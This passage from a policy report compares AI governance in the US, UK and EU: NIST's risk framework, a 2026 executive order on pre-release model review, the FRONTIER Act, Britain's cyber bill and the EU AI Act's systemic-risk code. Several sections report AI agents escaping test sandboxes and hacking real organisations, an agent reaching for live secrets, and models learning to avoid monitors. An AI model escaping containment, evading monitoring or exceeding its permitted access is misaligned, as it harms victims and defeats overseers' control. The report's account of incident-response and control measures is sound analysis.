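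To govern the risk, the chain decides who is responsible for the cameras, who may switch them off and what training the guards need. To map it, managers write down where the system will run and whom it could hurt. Here a false match means that a guard stops an innocent customer, a different harm from a phone unlocking for the wrong person. The managers then measure the error rates. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in 10,000 visitors from one ethnic group and one in 1,000 from another. If a shop has 5,000 daily visitors from each group, guards would stop an average of one innocent person from the first group every two days and five from the second every day. To manage the problem, the chain could require a closer match, have an employee compare the photographs before anyone approaches the shopper, or abandon the plan. If it goes ahead, it keeps tracking the error rates.

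NIST leaves it to the supermarket to decide whether five innocent people a day is too many. NIST says its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", meaning the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its aims. Discrimination law may still set a limit.

The lack of tiers follows from the same choice, because tiers carry duties and NIST, which is not a regulator, cannot impose any. Any boundary that suited a hospital would also be wrong for a toy maker. The freedom to decide how much risk to tolerate does limited damage for everyday risks, because an organisation that tolerates too many errors usually bears some of the harm itself through complaints, lawsuits and lost customers. But a developer that tolerates a small chance of its model helping to start an epidemic accepts that risk for millions of people who have never used the model, and it could not compensate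 them afterwards.

NIST applied the method to chatbots and image generators in July 2024 with a generative AI profile. A profile adapts the four functions to a particular technology or setting, according to *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, an Open Casebook legal textbook that reprints the document. The generative AI profile covers twelve risks, including invented facts, biased output, leaks of personal data, and easier access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Like the drafters in Beijing, NIST's staff put everyday and extreme risks in one list without ranking them. They proposed actions for each risk, so a developer could map who might seek weapons knowledge and measure how much of it the model provides, but the developer must again decide for itself how much is too much.

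NIST is revising the framework but has not replaced version 1.0. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Misinformation is a common everyday harm, and unequal treatment is the problem in the supermarket case. The chain could still measure its error rates by group under a revised text, but it would have less encouragement to do so. The edits may also affect more than NIST's readers, because some laws reward companies for following its guidance. The agency's newer work leans towards security. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

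### Thirty days with the government

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May 2026 but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly heard from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The version he signed twelve days later expressly creates no licence or permit for new models.

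*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, outlines the procedure. Federal agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development will qualify. If it will, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two then choose "trusted partners" who will also get the model early.

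The order's 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release. The public may have to wait longer, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access.

The wait is meant to give defenders a head start, because a model that can find security flaws in a hospital's software is useful to criminals as well as to the hospital. If the hospital's engineers can search their own systems with the model for a few weeks first, they may fix a flaw before criminals can look for it. The order also set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury, where government and industry can share the flaws they find and decide which to repair first.

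This is a capability threshold, whereas President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office, used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Under earlier agreements with NIST, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the agency access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that those agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting.

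The agencies had until 1 August to finish the arrangement. That month the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details, according to the news site Semafor. Semafor also cites a Politico report that the vetting would apply only to top-tier products from American developers and would exempt cheaper AI software. This gives a rough idea of the scope, but the threshold for vetting remains unknown.

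The exemptions matter because an attacker does not need the best model on the market. A cheaper model that finds fewer flaws may be enough against a small-town water company that has not updated its software in years. An attacker could also use a foreign model. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that got past a British sandbox, would have been outside this review however well it could hack.

The order also covers only one kind of extreme risk. Its tests measure cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at troubleshooting virology experiments would not qualify on that ground. The order does not cover everyday harms. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation objects that it leaves out lending, hiring and health care, where researchers have documented unequal results from algorithms. The NIST framework is the right place to deal with loan decisions, rather than a review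 of hacking ability, but it is about to lose some of its language on the subject.

The Congressional Research Service lists further ways the scheme could miss a problem. A major developer might decline to take part, the government might draw the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem. The order also provides no new funding. And if agencies gather sensitive details about the strongest models in one place, that collection will be a target for foreign spies.

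### What "voluntary" meant in the summer of 2026

Within weeks of the signing, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. The fullest account is *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the policy consultant De Mooy (2026). De Mooy describes the suspension of several models, while the Congressional Research Service refers to a single model with advanced cyber capabilities. A law-firm article in the National Law Review attributes that summer's withdrawals to an executive order, but Order 14409 does not authorize withdrawals. Export-control law does let officials restrict sensitive technology, and companies cannot opt out of it.

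Universities, banks and health systems that had built services on Anthropic's models learned without warning that the government could cut off access to a supplier's models. De Mooy found no published criteria for the decision and no defined process for restoring access.

OpenAI's turn came with GPT-5.6, which it released only to a limited group for two weeks. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations had approved access, and nobody has published how they were chosen. Access is commercially valuable because a security firm with the model can sell protection that a rival without it cannot. De Mooy calls this an industrial policy without accountability. The episode also left basic questions about the 30 days unsettled, including when they begin, what justifies an extension, and what happens if they run out before the government decides.

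The review was still formally voluntary, and neither event proves otherwise. But a company that declines it remains subject to export controls, and after June companies had an example of what those controls could do. De Mooy thinks the laboratories probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying, which is a reasonable inference. Companies also have a milder incentive, since they could advertise a completed review to customers. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the Anthropic suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

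### How much of the review has to be secret

De Mooy accepts that the government should review models with advanced hacking ability before release, but she objects to the procedure and offers export control as a better example. For decades, officials published the encryption key length above which export rules applied to a product, but kept their methods of assessing products classified. Exporters could tell whether the rules covered their products without learning how the government broke codes. De Mooy wants officials to name the kinds of AI capability that trigger a review, so that developers can predict before a training run ends whether their model will need one.

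She also wants a firm deadline for reviews. If officials miss it, the developer should be free to release the model unless they name a legal power to stop it. A review could end in permission, permission with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a specific law. Officials would give written reasons in every case, and a company could appeal to a different authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. By contrast, days after the signing, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

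Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy on two grounds. First, the review gives the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with offensive as well as defensive cyber operations, and no government would want to share that advantage. Second, the columnist doubts there is much to hide so far, since aviation took decades to become safe and nobody yet has a test that can certify an AI model as safe. But the columnist concedes that countries do not approve medicines or test cars in secret, and that secrecy does little for confidence in the government's competence.

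There is a strong case for keeping the tests secret. If the questions leaked, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and foreign agencies would learn which weaknesses the United States looks for. There is also some reason to keep the threshold secret. The length of an encryption key is only a number, but a plain description of the hacking skill that worries the NSA might hint at what the NSA can do. It is hard to see what an adversary would gain from knowing the deadline, the appeal route or the number of models reviewed each year, but a hospital that runs on Anthropic's models needs to know how long an interruption could last.

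### Ten practices for agents that escape

While the White House kept its review private, agencies had to discuss in public a problem that arose that summer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the companies thought there might have been hundreds or thousands of such escapes.

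On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order requires agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. The practices are voluntary and apply mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

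| Stage | Practices | An example of what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | Give an agent only the access its task needs |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checks on the monitors | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundary |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Stop the agent and pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Proof of containment before restart | Replay the incident against the new controls |
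| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Send the victim a timeline and transcripts |

The agencies advise engineers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weak points in the controls. A conventional test environment needs to block only the actions its designers foresaw, but an agent given a goal may look for others. The agencies also warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. Earlier that month, Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had told Congress that companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there was too much data for people to read.

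If a model misbehaves during training, the developer's repair may teach it something unintended. For example, a model penalised whenever a monitor catches it could learn to avoid the monitor. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies therefore ask for what they call training-safe recovery, in which the repair neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect next time.

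A control incident is a significant "uninstructed" action by which an agent breaks the limits its operator set, and a near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become one. If a stranger hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies class the action as instructed, so the main cause is an ordinary attack. The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is harder to classify because the company had prompted them to pursue advanced exploitation as part of a test. It still seems to fit the definition, since OpenAI had not told them to attack another company.

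The definition covers unauthorised payments as well as catastrophes and hacking, so the refund-issuing agent in the Chinese law-firm example could qualify if the sums were significant. The document is therefore one of the few federal texts that put an everyday failure and the early signs of an extreme one under the same procedure.

The guidance is weakest on reporting. The agencies expect companies to meet their existing legal duties to report cyberattacks, but telling NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses is voluntary. A company therefore has little reason to disclose an embarrassing escape that had no outside victim. The agencies also encourage companies to bring in independent auditors, which addresses criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research organisations and neglect established security firms.

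Courts may still give the practices some force. The National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used its AI reasonably. NIST also plans to update its main guide on computer incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, and may add a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Under that second part, a secure system that gives a patient the wrong advice would also count as an incident.

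### The Great American AI Act becomes the FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace much of this voluntary system with a statute. On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and catastrophic risk, and would have blocked state AI rules for three years. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

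The two sponsors introduced the part on the most advanced models as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as a way to oversee the largest developers while sparing smaller ones. Unlike the NIST framework, the narrower bill has risk tiers.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
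|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, later modifications included | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety policy; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification body |

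The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes almost all everyday harm. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, serious crime by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A fraud that took $10,000 from each of 100,000 people would also cost $1 billion, but it would be 100,000 separate incidents. States could still regulate how people use AI in hiring or lending.

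The bill would also settle some of the questions left open in the summer. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, but would have to give written reasons and state the conditions for lifting the order. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Another 19-day shutdown would still be possible. Such a suspension would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might still cite some other danger and use export controls.

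A rival proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test with an unreleased model. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing.

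The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is whether it should override state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, an aim similar to that of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws and keep stricter ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared ten days later. Under the revision, companies would have to meet a federal minimum plus any requirements California or New York adds, instead of the single set of rules in the original bill.

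Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte has a reason to hurry, because Democrats won both chambers in November and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to start again with a majority that needs Republican votes less.

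## United Kingdom: from AI safety to AI security

Britain has no general law on AI and leaves most everyday harms to existing regulators. Its central AI body tests the most capable models for severe risks, but only when developers agree to share them. The government set up that body as the AI Safety Institute around the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

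The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* sets out the change of remit. The institute would study how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said the work would not change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But Michael Birtwistle, associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, told LBC he was "deeply concerned" about the loss of attention to bias.

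Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that his own department would handle the work on bias. It would do so through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system is safe to adopt. Neither gives officials the power to stop a biased product. Kyle's department no longer exists, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Kyle also kept loss of control within the institute's remit, since he wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

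The institute kept fraud, an everyday risk, so the government did not quite divide extreme risks from everyday ones. The harms it dropped were ones that can occur without a criminal. For example, its remit covers a gang that clones a voice to empty a pensioner's account, but not a bank whose software turns down too many loan applicants from one ethnic group, even if the second harm affects more people.

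### Who deals with everyday harms

Britain chose to regulate AI sector by sector rather than through the single AI regulator once proposed by Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer. Each regulator applies the law it already enforces, whether or not AI caused the harm.

| Example | Regulator and law | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's AI agent leaks customers' details | Information Commissioner's Office; UK GDPR (data protection) | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
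| A social network leaves illegal deepfakes online | Ofcom; Online Safety Act 2023 | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| A hiring tool marks down women | Equality and Human Rights Commission; Equality Act 2010 | Investigations and legal notices, but no fines; applicants can sue the employer |
| A chatbot misleads shoppers about a price | Competition and Markets Authority; consumer law | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

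Some of these penalties are large, and they apply to small AI systems as well as frontier models. In Britain, the supermarket with face recognition cameras would have to satisfy data protection law, and a shopper stopped by guards because of a biased match could sue for discrimination. But the shopper would first have to find out that the software was biased, which is hard to tell from one mistaken stop. No British body has the job of testing the software for bias before shops buy it.

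Existing laws also do not always cover new products. Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social networks and search engines, and it does not always apply to a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* reports that in March 2026 the House of Lords backed a government amendment that would let ministers change the Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, defended the broad power by arguing that no stable technical line separates one kind of chatbot from another. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for online safety, replied that the amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". Peers also passed her stricter amendment by 203 votes to 148, against the government's wishes. Her amendment would make it an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing the risk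 that it promotes terrorism.

In July, the government asked for evidence on whether existing safety rules cover toys that contain AI, according to Turner's *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks*.

### A voluntary code for securing AI systems

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) came out on 31 January, two weeks before the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. It mainly covers attacks on AI systems and does not give guidance on biased decisions or on models that can provide dangerous information about weapons.

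The code has thirteen principles for developers, who create or adapt AI; system operators, who use it in their own organisations; and data custodians, who control the data. One company can be all three. Academics who build systems purely for research are exempt. The code has no risk tiers, so the same principles apply to a dentist's booking assistant and a frontier model.

Suppose a dental practice installs such an assistant. Under principle 2, the developer and the practice must give it only the permissions it needs in other systems, and assess the risks of granting them. The assistant needs to read and change the calendar, but it doesn't need access to medical records. If a stranger tricks it with hidden commands, they may be able to cancel a check-up, but they can't read anyone's medical history. Chinese and American officials give similar advice about agents.

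Principle 8 covers poisoned training data, which developers often discover late or never. Anyone who trains a model on public data must record where the data came from and how they obtained it, and should include each page's address and the time they copied it. If researchers later report that someone planted false drug doses on a health forum during one week in March, the developer can check whether it copied the forum that week.

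Under Principle 9, developers must put every model and system they release through a security assessment, and operators must test each one again before they start using it. Both should use independent testers for security tests.

The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards bodies do. Its basic provision on human oversight, that designers should build in the means for people to supervise a system, is only a recommendation. That is a weakness if the concern is loss of control. Even the requirements apply only to companies that choose to follow the code.

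The government borrowed the vocabulary because it wanted the code to become an international standard. It planned to submit the code and an implementation guide to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies and governments from well beyond Europe, and then to revise the code to match what ETSI adopted. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025. The National Cyber Security Centre promotes the code and the specification together in a set of slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. It describes itself there as neither a policy department nor a regulator, so it can recommend the standard but not enforce it.

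Britain has taken this route before with internet-connected devices such as cameras and doorbells. It published a voluntary code for them in 2018, and ETSI turned the code into a standard. In 2024 a British law made a few of the most basic provisions compulsory, so makers can no longer ship every camera with the same easily guessed password. If AI security moved at that speed, the first binding rules would arrive around 2030.

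### The minister's speech of October 2026

The institute's testing depends on cooperation from foreign companies and the American government. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Trump administration later blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in a speech at Imperial College London that testing had resumed. In a statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he credited several weeks of talks with the companies and the American government, and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models under evaluation.

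The statement opened with deepfake fraud and with "nudification" tools, which criminals use to humiliate and blackmail people. The measures that followed were mostly about cyberattacks and agents. Officials had used frontier models to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the code of 18 departments, and would extend the programme. They had also started to plan how the government should respond if AI agents cause serious harm, because an incident involving agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

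Narayan also said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. These included ways to identify and report near misses and to study AI incidents so that others could learn from them. He told AI companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, but he announced no penalty for doing so.

In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government would only "consider", "explore" or "look at" its proposals, with no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even incident reporting, the most modest proposal, might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services.

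### What the cyber bill would add

The bill would update 2018 regulations that set security duties for essential services such as water, energy and health, and extend them to data centres and firms that run other companies' IT. A regulated organisation would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Some organisations would also have to warn affected customers. The reporting duty would cover significant breaches that have not yet interrupted a service, such as an intrusion into a hospital's network.

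A week after the speech, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI, so Polo's complaint that there was no new power is out of date, though her complaint about developers largely stands. In *Cyber security*, Jack Miller, chief technology officer of the security firm HelmGuard, describes the clause as a power for the government to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Onwurah asked for an example of what it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

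Suppose a water company uses an agent to schedule repairs, and the agent shuts down a pumping station without permission. Under the bill, the company must report the incident, and the government can ask how the agent got out of control. If a safeguard blocks the agent's command and the water keeps flowing, reporting is voluntary, even though near misses are the early warning of problems with agents, as Miller rightly argues. At his own firm, an agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems, and the firm's defences stopped it.

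The bill might still cover the developer of the water company's model by another route. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that a model used by an energy company or data centre could make its developer a "critical supplier". Officials could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions, wherever it was based. Smith reads the bill much more broadly than Miller does. Even if Smith is right, the power would depend on who buys the model and whether ministers choose to use it. It would not oblige every frontier developer to test its models or report a model's escape from its laboratory.

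Some members of Parliament wanted the government to do more. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, a group of MPs proposed in May emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres that threatened lives or national security, but the government did not endorse the proposal. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko tabled amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. Lord Birt wanted a single regulator for cyber resilience across the economy, but the government rejected the idea.

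The main argument against a law forcing AI developers to allow independent testing is that Britain could lose access to models from the United States and China. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this argument in early December, after the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that developers must allow such testing, as Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports. The concern is reasonable, but Britain had no AI law when Washington shut the institute out. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. On those figures, lighter regulation may help, but not by much.

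The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement under which developers would disclose risks, report incidents quickly and accept independent checks. He hopes to secure it when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the government's AI Security Institute wrote to warn him in late November that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though the institute called this highly uncertain.

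The bill is close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December. Three days after the Commons debate, the Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption to its online services, later found to be caused by a cyberattack. Burnham said the attackers appeared to have used AI. Ministers now plan an amendment requiring a review of whether the new rules should cover government services, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The AI clause will take longer to have any effect because the government must still consult industry and write secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

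## European Union: one binding law with a code of practice beneath it

The European Union covers extreme and everyday risks in one statute, which binds companies in all 27 member countries and foreign companies that sell there. The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It contains two systems of risk tiers. The first classifies AI systems by their use and mainly concerns everyday harms. The second applies to general-purpose models regardless of use and has an upper tier for the models that lawmakers thought most likely to cause extreme harm.

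One product can come under the rules for both extreme and everyday risks. Suppose a software firm builds a tool for sorting job applications on top of a leading chatbot model. The model's developer has to check whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and once the postponed rules apply, the software firm will have to check whether its tool discriminates against women. The developer must also give the firm enough information about the model to build on it safely.

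### Four tiers for uses

An overview by the EU's executive, the European Commission's *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school; face databases built by scraping the internet | Nobody may sell or use it | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk | Sorting job applications; credit scoring; marking exams; safety parts of transport systems | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, let people oversee the system | €15 million or 3% |
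| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI; label and mark generated content | €15 million or 3% |
| Minimal | Spam filters; video games | None specific to the tier | – |

The supermarket's face recognition cameras would be in the high-risk tier. Police use of such cameras to identify people live in a public place would be prohibited, with narrow exceptions. Neither the Act nor the American NIST framework sets a maximum error rate for the supermarket's system. But the Act would require the maker of the software to look for biases likely to cause discrimination and correct them, which NIST can only suggest.

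An AI system falls in the Act's high-risk tier if it serves a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside check before sale. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. The company makes that judgement itself, but it must record its reasons and enter the system in a public register.

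The newest prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the prohibition. A developer breaks the rule by selling a system designed for this purpose, or an ordinary image generator that readily produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. If a determined user defeats a good filter, the developer is not automatically at fault, but it must correct the weakness when someone reports it. The user breaks the law whether or not the developer does.

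The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures in the table, or the lower one for smaller firms. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the limit is €2.1 billion for a prohibited practice and €900 million for a breach of the high-risk rules. The limit for developers of general-purpose models is also €15 million or 3% of turnover. A developer that fails to guard against biological weapons therefore risks less than half the maximum fine for a prohibited practice such as social scoring. However, the Commission can take a dangerous model off the market, which could cost its developer more than any fine.

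### The tier for "systemic risk"

A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

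The law defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

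The boundary therefore moves as the technology improves, and the definition leaves out much everyday harm, however common. Criminals can already clone voices with cheap tools, so a new frontier model that does the same adds no risk specific to its advanced capabilities. A model that could run a phone scam on a million people at once, adapting its story to each, might pose such a risk.

Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American FRONTIER Act, so the European tier also covers smaller models.

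The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model's particular characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. For example, an experimental training run might use 2 × 10^25 operations but produce a model no better than one that took a tenth as many. The developer has to submit evidence such as test results, and if the Commission finds it insufficient, the model stays in the tier.

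The Commission can also add a model below the compute threshold to the tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

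The experts who drafted the code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be in this tier. In a statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter* page published by the Future of Life Institute, an American AI-risk charity, they warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, add criteria based on capability or give developers a quick way to contest it. The 2026 amendments did not change the presumption.

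The Act is less clear about models that never leave the laboratory. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. This matters because the Hugging Face intrusion began with an unreleased model. The code of practice covers development before release, but it is voluntary and written for companies that intend to put a model on the European market.

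### Inside the Safety and Security chapter

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models in only a few lines. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, gives the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who chaired the working groups behind that chapter, wrote it over nine months with comments from companies and civil society.

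A signatory first writes a company safety policy and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit. In the policy, the company must describe the safeguards it would need at each level of risk and forecast when one of its models will reach a level that none has reached before. It must also explain how outsiders, including governments, can influence a decision to release a model. The company has to finalise the policy at least two weeks before release and review it every year, or sooner if a near miss suggests it no longer works.

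Next, the company lists the risks of the model itself. Four are compulsory, and METR (2025) uses the same four in a template that companies can adapt:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people or those who make important decisions.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. This is why the Commission's public statements list threats to fundamental rights as a fifth item. Discrimination could therefore fall under the law's extreme-risk duties, but the drafters thought those duties should cover only risks specific to the most capable models. A biased hiring tool would rarely qualify, because a much older model can be just as biased.

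For each risk, the company writes scenarios, collects outside information, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with risk tiers it has set itself. For biological weapons, a company might put a model in its lowest tier if the model is no more useful than a search engine. The next tier might be for models that can help a biology graduate fix a failed experiment, and the highest for models that can guide a beginner through the whole process. If a new model reaches the middle tier, the company adds the safeguards its policy requires, perhaps filtering answers or giving access only to approved laboratories, and assesses the risk again. It should release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

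The company decides what is acceptable. CSET notes that the tiers must nonetheless be measurable, based on capabilities and fixed in advance, so that a company cannot relax its standard just before a launch. A company could still choose a weak standard or revise its policy later, but it must log each change and the reason for it. The advantage over a purely voluntary policy is that a regulator sees the reasoning. Before releasing a model, signatories also send the AI Office a report on the risks they found and what they did about them, according to the law firm BCLP.

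The code also makes companies prepare for accidents. The drafters point out that records can be lost or overwritten before anyone realises that an incident was serious, so signatories must set up systems to keep them. Deadlines for a first report depend on the harm:

| Serious incident involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
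| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

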